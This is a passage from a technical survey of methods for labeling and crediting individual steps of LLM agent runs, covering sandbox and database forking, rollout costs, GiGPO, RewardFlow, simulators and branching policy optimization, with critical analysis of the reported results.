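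Fast copying may matter more during reinforcement learning, when expensive graphics processors can sit idle until every sandbox is ready. DeltaBox can fork up to 64 rollouts from one template at 0.55 to 5.1 ms each. Dong and colleagues calculate from separate measurements of a 7-billion-parameter model that the processors would be busy 95–97% of the time with DeltaBox, 66–67% with E2B and 47–57% with CubeSandbox. They did not measure this in a full training run, and the gap would shrink if the rollouts took longer.

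### Copying a browser or a large program while it runs

In *TClone*, Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) built a system for agents that work on a full desktop. It copies the open windows, browser, files and running programs together, and it runs the display server inside the container so that the copy includes the windows. The researchers modified the Linux kernel to let the copies share memory.

One test used a Chromium browser workspace with 168 processes, which would need about 2 gigabytes of extra memory per copy without memory sharing. TClone made 16 simultaneous copies in about 10 seconds, while CRIU took more than 50. TClone's copying is far slower than DeltaBox's forks, but its test is probably a better guide for web agents because it includes a real desktop. Complete tasks, including time spent waiting for GPT-5.5, ran up to 1.5 times as fast with TClone as with CRIU and 1.9 times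 as fast as with virtual machines.

When TClone copies a desktop, it closes all connections to outside servers, because the server would confuse the messages of two copies sharing a connection. Each copy then has to reconnect. But all eight browsers still have the same login cookie, so a real shop would treat them as one customer with one cart.

Changing the kernel also requires control of the machine, which users of shared computers often don't have. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) avoids this requirement by building on gVisor, an ordinary program that imitates the Linux kernel. gVisor itself tracks every process, file and internal connection, so TimeTravelContainer can copy a running container without administrator rights or changes to the real kernel.

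The NVIDIA team tested forking on chip-design software, which takes a long time to start and keeps gigabytes of data in memory. Saving a session to disk and loading it into a new process took 86.5 seconds for one design and 185.7 seconds for a larger one. Forking the running session took 1.03 seconds for the first design and 3.01 seconds for the larger one. These tests replayed fixed sequences of tool commands without a language model, so they measure the time spent copying sessions and running tools, but not an agent's total running time.

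The memory savings shrink as the copies diverge. Six separate sessions of the larger design needed 50.1 gigabytes at the start, compared with 14.0 gigabytes for six forks. After each session had run several checks and edits of its own, the totals were 62.4 and 40.9 gigabytes. Forking would probably save less memory for rollouts that run to the end of a long task than for short branches in a search.

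TimeTravelContainer can also move an idle copy's private memory to disk and load it back as needed. That would suit a labeling system that keeps the state after every step of a run and launches the rollouts later, when processors are free.

### Branching a database

If the database is small, the simplest solution is to run it inside the sandbox, where a full snapshot will include it. This uses a lot of resources with a large database, and it doesn't work if the database runs on a separate server. Some databases can instead create *branches*, which share unchanged data but keep later changes separate.

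In *BranchBench*, Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026) tested several of these, along with two features of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. The table describes the methods most relevant to rollouts.

| Method | How it works | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL clone | Copies the database's files, with copy-on-write if the file system supports it | Every program must disconnect from the original first |
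| PostgreSQL savepoint | Marks a point inside an open transaction and later undoes everything after it | One branch at a time |
| Neon | Branches from a point in the log of changes and gives each branch its own server | Slow to create; at most 20 active at once in the tests |
| Dolt | Stores data in a tree that branches can share, much as Git does | Reads slow down as branches and changes accumulate |

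No system completed all five of the researchers' workloads within two hours. In a tree search of 1,000 steps, Dolt completed 170 and Neon completed 33. Neon took about 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch, but Dolt's reads could be thousands of times slower than Neon's. Some of the difference in branching speed came from network delays, because Neon ran as a cloud service and Dolt ran on the researchers' own server.

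Step labeling is easier than that tree search because it makes several copies of one state and discards each copy after the outcome check. The two PostgreSQL methods failed on three of the five workloads but completed the two that discarded every branch right after evaluating it. Both methods still require some control over the website. A shop's server normally completes a separate transaction for each order, so engineers can't wrap a whole rollout in one savepoint without changing how the server works. They also have to disconnect the server from the database before cloning it.

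The number of copies is also new for databases. Labeling a ten-step run with eight rollouts per step takes up to 80 short-lived copies. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) contrasts the few long-lived branches that developers make with the hundreds or thousands of temporary states that a tree search can need. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often.

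### Undoing changes on a remote service

None of these methods helps with a service that someone else runs and that offers no snapshots. Planarian deals with some of these cases by recording how to undo each change. It places a *proxy*, a program that passes requests along, between the agent and the service. The current version handles database requests written in SQL, the standard database language:

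1. The proxy checks whether it can undo the request, and rejects it if it can't.
2. It saves the rows that the request will change, makes the change, and records which rows were affected. All of this happens in one transaction, so either every part succeeds or none does.
3. When Planarian takes a snapshot of the sandbox, it notes how many requests the proxy has handled so far.
4. To return to that snapshot, it undoes the later requests in reverse order and then restores the sandbox.

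If the agent adds a row to the database for an order of blackout shades, for example, the undo action deletes that row. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded requests from 50 database tasks, taking a snapshot after each request and rolling back both the sandbox and the database. This added 3% to the total time. Individual requests took 1.3 times as long, but they were short compared with the model calls.

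The approach works only for actions that another action can reliably undo. Other kinds of service would each need their own rules, and a sent email cannot be unsent. Huang and colleagues exclude emails and online payments from what TClone can roll back, and suggest holding such actions back or asking for approval first. As with purchases, rollouts that depend on these actions need a test version of the service.

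Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent can see. In a real shop, another customer might buy the last set of shades between the snapshot and the rollback, and undoing the agent's order wouldn't bring that stock back. Even in a private database, the restored state may differ from the saved one. For example, PostgreSQL doesn't reuse an automatically assigned order number after the order is deleted, which is harmless unless the outcome check depends on a particular number.

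After a rollback in Planarian, the agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt and receives a note about what happened. This can help the agent a lot. In a version of the game Mario, an agent that could roll back scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't. But all the rollouts for a step label have to start from the same agent context, so engineers using Planarian for labeling would have to restore that context as well.

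They would also have to run the rollouts one at a time. Planarian can fork the local sandbox, but it blocks the fork from using the proxy unless the remote service supports its own branches. Without those branches, two rollouts would change the same records, and undoing one could damage the other. Eight rollouts against a service without branches therefore take about eight times as long as one, plus the time to undo each.

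## What live rollouts cost and how to run fewer

Even with fast forks and enough machines to run every rollout at once, labeling a run takes many times more steps than the run itself. Suppose a run has T steps, and engineers launch N rollouts after every step except the last, whose label is the outcome of the run. If every rollout also ends at step T, one launched after step t takes T − t further steps. Over the whole run, the rollouts take

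N × T(T − 1) / 2

further steps. With 20 steps and five rollouts after each, this is 950 steps to label 20. Early steps cost the most because their rollouts have furthest to go, and the first six account for more than half of the 950.

Replay doubles the total to 1,900 steps, because the browser has to repeat the t recorded steps before each rollout and so executes T steps every time. The replayed steps take environment time but use no tokens.

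| Length of run | Further steps, N = 5 | Executed steps with replay | Pages the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 225 | 450 | 1,650 |
| 20 | 950 | 1,900 | 13,300 |
| 50 | 6,125 | 12,250 | 208,250 |

The last column assumes that the agent's context keeps every page seen so far and that the model rereads all of them at each step. The number of pages read then grows with the cube of the run's length. At 2,000 tokens per page, labeling the 20-step run means reading about 27 million tokens, compared with 420,000 for the run itself. Servers that cache text they have already processed avoid most of this rereading, because each rollout adds only its own new pages. All the rollouts together add fewer than 950. Showing the model less also reduces the reading, as in *PRO-CUA*, where the agent receives only the latest screenshot and the text of its earlier thoughts and actions.

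If each step takes 3 seconds for the model and 1.5 seconds for the page, and each restore takes 0.4 seconds, the 950 steps take 71 minutes of machine time and the 95 restores take 38 seconds. Replaying the recorded actions instead of restoring would add about 24 minutes. If all 95 rollouts run at once, they finish in under 90 seconds, but this requires 95 live copies of the browser and website, each waiting for the model two-thirds of the time.

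These counts are often too low because agents that fail tend to keep going until they reach the step limit. With a limit of 30 steps, rollouts from the 20-step run could take twice as many steps as the formula gives.

Few papers report machine hours for labeling alone. IPR's total of 5.3 hours on eight processors, for example, includes training. In mathematics, Sun and colleagues built their dataset of 50,000 labeled steps in about 260 hours on four A100 graphics processors, which is about 1,040 processor-hours, or 75 processor-seconds per step. If renting a processor cost $2 per hour, the whole dataset would cost about $2,100. Labels for agents would usually cost more each because a browser or sandbox has to run alongside the model, and the mathematics figure already includes two of the savings described below.

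### More rollouts for uncertain steps

A step needs fewer rollouts when nearly all of them succeed or nearly all fail than when about half succeed. The adaptive sampling method of Ma and colleagues starts with six rollouts per step and can go up to 32. It averaged 20.0 rollouts on steps with estimated success rates between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 6.9 on steps below 0.2 and 7.1 on steps above 0.8. Earlier methods often used 16 for every step.

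This allocation is close to what the coin-toss formula gives. For equal standard errors, a step with a success rate of 0.5 needs about 2.8 times as many rollouts as one with a rate of 0.1, and the procedure used 2.9 times as many in the middle range as at the bottom. The total saving depends on how many steps have success rates near 0 or 1. If most of an agent's steps have rates near 0.5, adaptive sampling uses more rollouts than a fixed 16 per step.

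Stopping early may also give a label of zero to a step that sometimes leads to success. A step with a true success rate of 0.2 produces six failures in a row 26% of the time, and the average of 6.9 rollouts at the low end suggests that sampling usually stops soon after such a start. This error matters most for hard tasks, where a success rate of 0.2 may be the best an agent can do.

Ma and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics. For agents, engineers would have to keep each snapshot until sampling stops, and some rollouts would have to wait for the results of others. The method therefore suits long labeling jobs better than reinforcement learning, where processors may sit idle while the last few rollouts finish.

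Sun and colleagues vary the number of rollouts by problem instead of by step. They start with 16 from the beginning of a problem and add more until more than ten have succeeded, so hard problems get more rollouts at every step. This helps avoid the false zeros.

### Searching for the first error

For a failed run, it may be enough to find the step where it went wrong. A binary search starts by running rollouts from the middle step. If they do well, the error must come later, and if they do badly, it must be at that step or earlier. The search repeats this on the remaining half until it has isolated one step. It then labels every step before the error as good, and the error and every later step as bad.

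If the error is at step 13 of 20, a binary search checks steps 10, 15, 13 and 12. With five rollouts from each, the agent takes 150 further steps, compared with 950 for five rollouts from every step.

Sun and colleagues compared three searches on the same 800 failed solutions. The sequential search checks steps in order until it finds the error. Their adaptive search is a binary search that starts at an earlier step on hard problems, where errors tend to come sooner, and adjusts the number of rollouts as described above.

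| Search | Steps checked | Rollouts | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Binary | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| Adaptive binary | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

The better starting point reduced the number of steps checked by only 3%. Nearly all the difference between the last two rows comes from running fewer rollouts at each step. The solutions averaged only about ten steps, so the reduction might be larger on long runs.

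A binary search relies on success rates staying high until the error and low from then on. This doesn't hold when an agent undoes a mistake. In a seven-step shopping run where the agent starts with a 0.6 chance of success, Sun and colleagues' threshold of half the starting rate counts a step as wrong if the success rate after it is 0.3 or less.

| Step | Action | Success rate afterwards | Label from the search |
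|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for blackout shades | 0.6 | Good |
| 2 | Opens the wrong product | 0.2 | Good |
| 3 | Goes back to the results | 0.6 | Good |
| 4 | Opens the right product | 0.8 | Good |
| 5 | Picks the wrong width | 0.25 | Bad |
| 6 | Picks the right color | 0.25 | Bad |
| 7 | Buys the shades | 0 | Bad |

The labels depend on where the search begins. Here it checks steps 4, 6 and 5 and finds the wrong width. But it never checks step 2, so it labels the wrong click there as good, and it also labels the right color as bad. If it had checked step 2 first, it would have stopped at that click and labeled going back and opening the right product as bad.

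The search is better justified if it looks for the point of no return, because once the rollout policy has no chance of success, it can't regain one later in the same run, provided it might have taken the recorded actions itself. But this point is often uninformative. For a shopping agent it is usually the click on "Buy", and the outcome check has already shown that the purchase was wrong. Finding the point is more useful when an agent deletes a file or sends a message halfway through a task. Even then, a few failed rollouts can't distinguish a success rate of zero from a low one.

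### Runs that meet in the same state

Reinforcement learning often runs each task several times anyway. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, an agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its score compared with the group's average. All the steps in an attempt share that advantage. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, noticed that these attempts often pass through the same states, so the data already contains comparisons between actions. Their method, GiGPO, uses them as follows:

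1. Run the task eight times from the same starting state.
2. Find every state that occurs more than once, in different runs or within one run.
3. Score each action taken from that state by the later rewards in its own run, discounted by how many steps away they are.
4. Subtract the average score for that state, which gives a step-level advantage.
5. Add this to the advantage of the whole run.

The method needs no restores and no extra rollouts. Its additional calculations took 0.54 seconds of a training iteration of about 363 seconds, or 0.15%. Feng, Xue and colleagues report "< 0.002%", probably because they put a percent sign on a fraction.

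One of their examples starts from a page of search results. In one run, the agent opens the second product, which is wrong, goes back, opens the first product and buys it successfully. In another, it clicks "Next Page" and eventually fails. With a discount of 0.95 per step, opening the second product scores 0.86, opening the first scores 0.95, and "Next Page" scores 0. The order is right, but the average is 0.60, so the wrong product gets an advantage of +0.26, almost as much as the right one's +0.35. Each score comes from a single continuation, so an action gets credit or blame for whatever happened later in that run. Like a label from one rollout, the score is very noisy, and it becomes useful only when training averages it over many tasks.

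Compared with GRPO, it raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, from 77.6% to 90.2% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 75.2% on WebShop. These are averages over three training runs.

GiGPO depends on states recurring, and if none do, it reduces to GRPO. On ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the groups contained only one visit, and *Back to the Definition* (2026) likewise found that over 60% of steps on ALFWorld and WebShop belonged to groups of two or more. Many of the early matches came from agents looping back to the same states. Late in training, most groups had six to eight members because all eight runs followed much the same route. If the runs also take the same action from a state, comparing them measures only chance differences in what happened afterwards.

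Matching states by their text is unusually easy in WebShop and ALFWorld, because an agent that returns to the same page or room sees the same text. A live shop changes its advertisements and recommendations on each visit. Different states can also produce the same text. In ALFWorld, the text may show that the agent is carrying an apple but not whether it has washed it. The method Choudhury used to average whole runs avoids this error by matching the full history, but far fewer steps then match.

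For agents that talk to customers, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) has the agent write a short structured summary of the situation before each action, then groups the turns whose summaries match. In its example, the agent is about to book a restaurant in three runs without knowing the day. In two runs it asks for the day and later succeeds, while in the third it books anyway and fails. The method works even with inaccurate summaries, as long as the agent makes the same mistake each time.

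### Joining runs into a map

GiGPO judges an action by its own run, so a good action followed by a blunder looks bad. Feng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RewardFlow*, correct for this by joining the runs into a graph. Matching states become points on a map, and the observed actions become one-way routes between them. If d(s) is the smallest number of steps from state s to a success in any run, the state's potential is

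Φ(s) = γ^d(s)

or zero if no route leads to a success. An action from s to s′ earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s). With γ = 0.9, moving from two steps away to one step away earns 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09. If one run reaches the right product page and then wanders off, while another buys from that page, the first still earns credit for getting there.

Building the map takes 1.5 to 2.4 seconds per training step. Feng, Han and colleagues trained all three methods on Qwen2.5 models under the same settings and measured these success rates:

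| Model and environment | GRPO | GiGPO | RewardFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 49.5% | 50.8% | 62.8% |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 45.1% | 60.7% | 66.4% |
| 3B, ALFWorld | 49.2% | 64.6% | 75.5% |
| 3B, WebShop | 49.0% | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 70.6% | 80.7% | 84.6% |
| 7B, WebShop | 65.1% | 70.6% | 74.7% |

These results are also an independent check on GiGPO. It beat GRPO in all six comparisons, but only slightly for the smallest model on ALFWorld, where its developers had reported a gain of 13 points.

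RewardFlow's lead comes partly from better matching. It uses rules written separately for each environment, such as one that records whether the agent has washed the apple, and it removes invalid actions. In a separate test with the 3B model on ALFWorld, giving GiGPO the same preparation raised its score from 75.2% to 78.6%, compared with 82.8% for RewardFlow, so the preparation accounted for nearly half of the original gap. Anyone using either method on a new website would have to write new rules for it.

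A potential also differs from a success rate. If one run in eight buys the right shades from a page by luck, that page gets the same potential as one from which all eight runs succeed in the same number of steps. Rollouts would label the two pages 1/8 and 1. RewardFlow can therefore favor short but unreliable routes, especially on sites that behave unpredictably. It also provides no signal when every run fails, because the map then contains no successes to measure from. On ALFWorld, the 3B agent reached 7.0% success when trained on the map's rewards alone, 59.4% when trained on the runs' outcomes alone, and 75.5% when trained on both.

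### Paying once for a scorer

Pooling makes ordinary runs more informative. A trained PRM reuses existing labels, so scoring a new step takes one pass through the PRM instead of several rollouts. If that pass costs very little compared with a label, the PRM saves money overall once it has scored more new steps than it was trained on.

This assumes that the new steps resemble the old ones, and scorers often work poorly outside the setting they were trained in. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) used three existing reward models to choose among eight runs of each task on four agent benchmarks. With Qwen3.5-9B as the agent, the chosen runs succeeded between 52.2% and 54.9% of the time on average, compared with 54.7% for runs picked at random. The RewardFlow paper also added several fixed scorers to GRPO on ALFWorld. The best of them finished at 48.4% success,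 slightly below the 50.0% of GRPO without a scorer. A PRM trained on rollouts from the same environment should do better, but it saves rollouts only in that environment, and the agent eventually changes enough to require new labels.

### Judging actions that nobody executes

PRO-CUA avoids rollouts by having a model judge proposed clicks on recorded screens, but it still needs live runs to collect those screens. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempts 256 tasks of up to 20 steps, for a total of at most 51,200 live steps. Running five rollouts after each of those steps could add another 2.4 million live steps.

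PRO-CUA raised Qwen3-VL-4B's success rate on live websites in WebVoyager from 27.5% to 42.4%. A simpler method, which rewarded actions only if they matched those in the agent's own successful runs, reached 34.7%. PRO-CUA also led on Mind2Web-Live, but on Online-Mind2Web it scored 28.8% and the simpler method scored 29.9%.

On WebVoyager, most of the judge's advantage over the matching rule came from having more training data, because a judge can also score steps from failed runs, where there is no successful action to match. When both methods trained only on screens from successful runs, the judge's rewards led to 36.6% success, only about two points above the matching rule.

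The judge can't see the next page, so it may approve a click on the right size even if that size is out of stock or the menu is broken. Its reward measures whether an action looks sensible, which is often a good guide on familiar websites but a poor one on sites that behave oddly. No direct comparison with rollout labels on the same screens exists, so it is unknown how much is lost by using the judge instead.

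Judges also differ in strictness. GPT-5-mini approved about half of the proposed actions and Qwen3-VL-4B over 70%, yet agents trained on their verdicts did almost equally well. Training compares several proposals for the same screen, so leniency toward all of them does little harm.

### Reading scores from the agent's own probabilities

Oh and colleagues dispense with both rollouts and judges. Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement while penalizing them for moving away from an earlier version of the model, called the reference. If β sets the strength of that penalty and training reaches the best possible policy π*, then

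π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp(A(s, a) / β)

Training has raised the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowered that of the others. Taking logarithms gives the advantage directly:

A(s, a) = β × log[π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

If the reference model opens a product with probability 0.2 and the trained agent opens it with probability 0.6, the ratio is 3, so the score with β = 1 is +1.1. If the probability of opening another product falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the score is −1.1. Computing these scores takes one pass through each model, and the formula still holds when the website is unpredictable.

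The formula is exact only for a perfectly trained policy, and it gives the advantage for whatever reward the developers used in training. A model trained on mathematics and coding may have learned little about buying shades. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify how close public models come to being perfectly trained. They also had to use other public versions of each model as the reference, because developers don't usually release the true one.

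In the WebShop test, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 26.4% of its runs. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight runs raised this to 42.0%, close to the 49.0% of tasks on which at least one run succeeded. But on two of the four benchmarks, choosing among eight runs did no better than one run at temperature 0. Oh and colleagues selected the best way of combining scores for each task, which biases these figures upward, though they report that a single fixed choice still beat the other scorers.

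A smaller experiment tested how much the reference matters. A 3B model trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, made 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles, and the scores were used to choose one attempt per puzzle. Choosing with the true reference always gave a successful attempt, but choosing with a substitute, which is all most users have, was only 4.1 percentage points better than chance. Most of the tests also rank complete runs, so they are limited evidence that the scores can replace labels for single steps.

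### Rollouts on imagined pages

Rollouts can also be run in a learned simulator instead of on the live website. *WebWorld* (2026) trains a language model on recorded browsing to predict the next page from an instruction, the earlier pages and the actions so far. The environment state is then text, as it was in mathematics, so eight copies of a state can be made by reusing the same prompt. Simulated purchases also charge nobody and can be undone.

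*WebSynthesis* (Gao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) searches for good runs inside such a simulator. The search averages a reward model's scores for the predicted pages, so the resulting values are not measured success rates. The simulator saves each predicted page under its address and reuses it whenever the agent returns. This keeps the site consistent, but a cart page could still show an empty cart after the agent has added the shades.

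An agent trained on about 4,000 of these imagined runs solved 20.15% of test tasks within three attempts, compared with 18.66% for an agent trained on 7,400 real runs. But the first agent also had extra training in reading web pages. Gao and colleagues found that the same training improved the second agent by 33.4%, which is probably more than enough to explain the gap. *DynaWeb* (2026) uses imagined runs directly for reinforcement learning and mixes in real expert runs, which may limit the harm from a faulty simulator.

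*AdvSim2Real* (2026) directly measured that harm. It compared four versions of an agent in a simulator and in a real browser, on 150 tasks with three runs each. Depending on the version, 35.6% to 51.8% of the paired runs succeeded only in the simulator, and 0.9% to 2.4% only in the browser. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, since a language model judged the simulated runs, while the browser runs had to pass a strict check. But the same judge accepted only 7.5% to 10.4% of the browser runs that had failed the check.

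This kind of optimism can remove the differences between labels, which does more damage than raising them all equally. One version of the agent never passed the browser check on 67 tasks, and the simulator counted 29 of those as successes in all three runs. On such tasks, rollouts in the simulator would give nearly every step a high label. Nine of the 29 involved choosing an item that met several conditions at once, as does shopping for shades of a given size, color and type. A simulator given the shopper's instruction may be especially prone to this error, because it can fill the search results with the requested product even if the real shop doesn't sell it.

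Simulation can also be slower than loading the live page. A model that writes 100 tokens per second needs 20 seconds to produce a page of 2,000 tokens, while a live page loads in a second or two. Servers can generate many pages at once, but simulating the 950 steps from the start of this section would still require about 1.9 million tokens. If engineers have a copy of the website that they can reset quickly, running the real code will often be cheaper and more accurate. Simulators make more sense for sites that engineers can't copy or where actions have irreversible consequences.

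## Branching rollouts inside reinforcement learning

Most of the methods so far label steps with rollouts, then use the labels to train a scorer or build training pairs. Reinforcement learning can skip that second stage, because the agent already plays each task several times in every round of training. If some of those runs start from a saved state in the middle of an earlier run, their outcomes can be used to credit single steps directly. The agent then has no scorer whose mistakes it can learn to exploit, but every round of training has to restore live environments.

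### Two baselines

Training methods assign credit by comparing each outcome with a baseline that represents what else might have happened. GRPO runs the agent several times from the beginning of the task and uses the group's average outcome as the baseline. It subtracts this average from each run's outcome and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The baseline reflects how hard the task is for the agent, but not how well a particular run was going by, say, its fifth step.

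PPO gets a finer baseline from a *critic*, a second network that predicts the value of each state. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces the critic with rollouts and credits each step with its advantage, computed as the difference between two consecutive step labels. The experiments used mathematics problems, which have no environment to restore. The policy doesn't train on the extra rollouts, which only estimate values, so most of a web agent's browsing would produce no training examples.

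### Siblings as each other's baseline

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, train on the extra rollouts as well. Their method, BPO, does the following for each task:

1. The agent plays the task once from start to finish.
2. The system picks the M steps at which the agent was least certain what to do. These are the branch points.
3. It restores the environment to its state before each of these steps, has the agent choose an action again K − 1 times, and plays each choice to the end.
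4. It credits each of the K actions at a branch point with its own return minus the average return of its siblings.

The *return* is the reward from that point on, which on most of these tasks is just the final outcome. Writing Gₖ for the return after action k, the credit is

Aₖ = Gₖ − (sum of the other siblings' returns) / (K − 1)

Suppose four siblings start from a page of search results for blackout shades. Two end with the right purchase and two fail. Each successful action gets 1 − 1/3, or +0.67, and each failed one gets 0 − 2/3, or −0.67.

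On average, this credit equals the true advantage. An action's own return averages Q(s, a). The siblings' actions all come from the same policy in the same state, so their returns average V(s), and the difference is the advantage. The siblings' average excludes the action's own return because including it would multiply every credit by (K − 1)/K, a reduction of a quarter when K = 4.

Each action gets only one rollout, so its credit is as unreliable as any other one-rollout label. Like GiGPO, the method relies on training over many tasks to average out this noise, but it creates repeated states deliberately instead of relying on them to occur by chance.

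### The variance that a shared history removes

Two runs of the same task can end differently for two reasons: they reached different states by step t, or they had different luck and made different choices from then on. The law of total variance separates these exactly. For returns G from the starting state,

Var(G) = E[Var(G | sₜ)] + Var(V(sₜ))

The first term is the average variance that remains once the state at step t is known. The second is the variance of the state's value, the part due to the history. Siblings share their history, so the second term doesn't affect comparisons between them. He and colleagues prove that with K returns in each comparison, the variance of the credit is K/(K − 1) times the sum of both terms for independent runs, but only K/(K − 1) times the first term for siblings.

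Suppose that half of the agent's runs reach a promising results page, where the chance of success is 0.8, and half reach a poor one, where it is 0.2. The overall success rate is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25. The difference between the pages accounts for 0.09 of this variance, leaving 0.16. With four runs per comparison, the variance of the credit is 0.33 for independent runs and 0.21 for siblings, a reduction of 36%.

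The proof assumes both methods use the same number of returns per comparison. Siblings do less well under a fixed budget, which has to cover several branch points. With four branch points and four siblings at each, BPO collects 13 returns per task, but each action still has only three siblings as its baseline. With thirteen independent runs, each run would have the other twelve as its baseline, which lowers their variance to 0.27 in the example. Siblings then do better only if the history explains more than about 19% of the variance.

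A corollary in the paper correctly states that later branch points reduce the variance further, because longer histories explain more of it. But the corollary is a poor guide to where to branch. For example, if the right shades are selected and all four siblings click "Buy", the variance and every credit are zero.

Branches that share a history can also differ by luck after the branch point. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) reduces this source of variance by giving both branches the same random numbers, much as the vine procedure did in 2015. If the branches' outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is 1 − ρ times what it would be with independent branches. In the paper's analysis, detecting a difference half as large takes about twice as many rollouts instead of four times as many. On seven question-answering benchmarks, the method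 scored 5.3 points higher than GRPO with Qwen2.5-3B and 4.5 points higher with the 7B version. It also used 68% fewer extra tokens than VinePPO. However, the search engine, document collection and grader were all deterministic. On a live shop, stock changes and timeouts would differ between the branches even if the model used the same random numbers.

### Steps before the branch point

The proof that the credit is right on average covers only actions at branch points. BPO also passes credit to the steps before a branch point, multiplying it by λ = 0.95 for each step back.

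On average, this passed-back credit contains no information about whether the earlier steps were good. Suppose the agent searched for 65 inches instead of 66, and the next page is a branch point. If all four sibling runs fail, every credit is zero, and the bad query gets no blame. If only the first run succeeds, by luck, its credit is +1, and the bad query gets nearly all of it. Given the state at the branch point, the siblings' credits average zero whatever came before. The four credits also always add up to zero, so they would cancel if all of them were passed back equally to the shared query.

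He et al. conclude from their proof that the whole training gradient is unbiased. This would follow if every step were a branch point. But with four branch points in a longer run, the method estimates the advantage at those four steps and assigns noise to the steps before them.

Yet dropping the passed-back credit lowered success by 1.8 to 2.4 points, which the proof gives no reason to expect. Chance may explain part of the drop, since scores varied by one to two points across three training runs. Another possible cause is that the first run differs systematically from its siblings. The system picks the branch points after seeing all of that run, and in one description of the method, the agent generates it somewhat greedily, favoring its most likely actions. If the first run does slightly better than its siblings as a result, its credit is positive on average, and passing it back reinforces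 the agent's earlier actions in that run whether or not they helped. That isn't credit assignment, but it could still improve an agent that is already fairly good.

The rollouts contain better information about the earlier steps. The average return from each branch point estimates the value of that state. VinePPO assigns credit using the difference between the averages at consecutive branch points, which estimates how much the steps between them helped.

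Yu, Chong and colleagues (2026) use a simpler remedy in *Shepherd* (unrelated to Math-Shepherd). Their system plays several complete runs and branches from them. Steps before the branch point get ordinary GRPO credit from comparing the complete runs, which is a crude but meaningful signal, and later steps get credit from comparing the branches that start at that point. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) similarly combines credit at branch points with credit for whole runs, and adds a comparison across tasks of the same type.

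In the Shepherd experiment, a second agent chose where to branch, and each training method generated about the same amount of text. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 26.1% of tasks before training, 34.2% after GRPO and 39.4% after training with branches. For Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B, the figures were 30.3%, 33.8% and 37.2%. The reported spread on each figure is about four points, so neither gain over GRPO is conclusive on its own, though the evidence is somewhat stronger because both models improved. Yu and colleagues didn't compare the second agent's choices with random branch points, so some of the gain may come from how well it chose them.

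### BPO's results and their budgets

He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on three environments and measured these success rates:

| Method | Returns per task | WebShop | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 62.1% | 60.5% | 24.0% |
| VinePPO | 8, plus 8 to estimate values | 63.5% | 61.2% | 25.1% |
| BPO | 13 before subsampling | 67.8% | 66.4% | 29.8% |

The paper describes the comparison as matched in compute because it subsamples BPO's 13 returns to match the number used by the other methods. But discarding finished rollouts doesn't recover the compute used to generate them, and BPO's 67.8% on WebShop also appears in an experiment with a stated budget of 13. That experiment provides a better comparison, since it includes 13 independent runs without branching, which reached 62.4%. BPO's lead is then 5.4 points instead of 5.7, so the larger number of returns explains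 very little of the lead.

Counting returns also overstates how much compute BPO uses. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* gives the compute for K continuations from a shared history as C_p + K·C_c, where C_p is the compute for the history and C_c is the compute for one continuation. K independent runs take K·(C_p + C_c). For example, four siblings that split halfway through a 20-step run take 50 steps in total, compared with 80 for four independent runs. If BPO's branch points fall halfway through a run on average, its 13 returns take about as much compute as seven full runs, slightly less than GRPO's eight.

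VinePPO normally launches several value rollouts from each state, but in this test it had only eight per task, spread over eight runs, so most states got none. BPO's 4.3-point lead on WebShop is evidence that it makes better use of a small budget, but it doesn't show which method would do better with a large one.

Another reason for caution is that BPO may have been compared with a weak baseline, which is easier to improve on. In both the GiGPO and RewardFlow experiments, plain GRPO took the same base model to a higher success rate on ALFWorld than BPO reached in its own experiments, though the setups differ and the figures aren't directly comparable. BPO's experiments also leave out GiGPO, the obvious competitor.

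*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a control that gives GRPO additional complete runs in place of the rollouts from restored states, so extra sampling alone can't explain a gain. More of these papers should use this control.

Restoring states added little time in BPO's tests. A snapshot took 42 milliseconds on WebShop, where an average rollout took 11.4 seconds, and 1.9 seconds on SWE-bench, where a rollout took 182 seconds. Training with BPO reached GRPO's final success rate in 8.2 hours instead of 13.5 on WebShop, and in 47.6 hours instead of 74.1 on SWE-bench.

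The overhead figures count one snapshot per branch point. But the system can't identify the most uncertain steps until the first run is over, and by then the sandbox's state has changed. The system therefore has to save the state at every step or replay the recorded actions. On SWE-bench, saving at all 25 permitted steps would take 48 seconds, about a quarter of a rollout. That isn't negligible, but it is still practical, particularly with the faster snapshots described earlier.

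### Choosing where to branch

BPO measures uncertainty at each step by the *entropy* of the first token the agent writes. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one choice and high when it spreads the probability over many. If the agent would almost always click the same product, branching at that step produces four nearly identical siblings. Branching gives a more useful comparison when the agent could plausibly click any of several products, because the siblings are more likely to differ.

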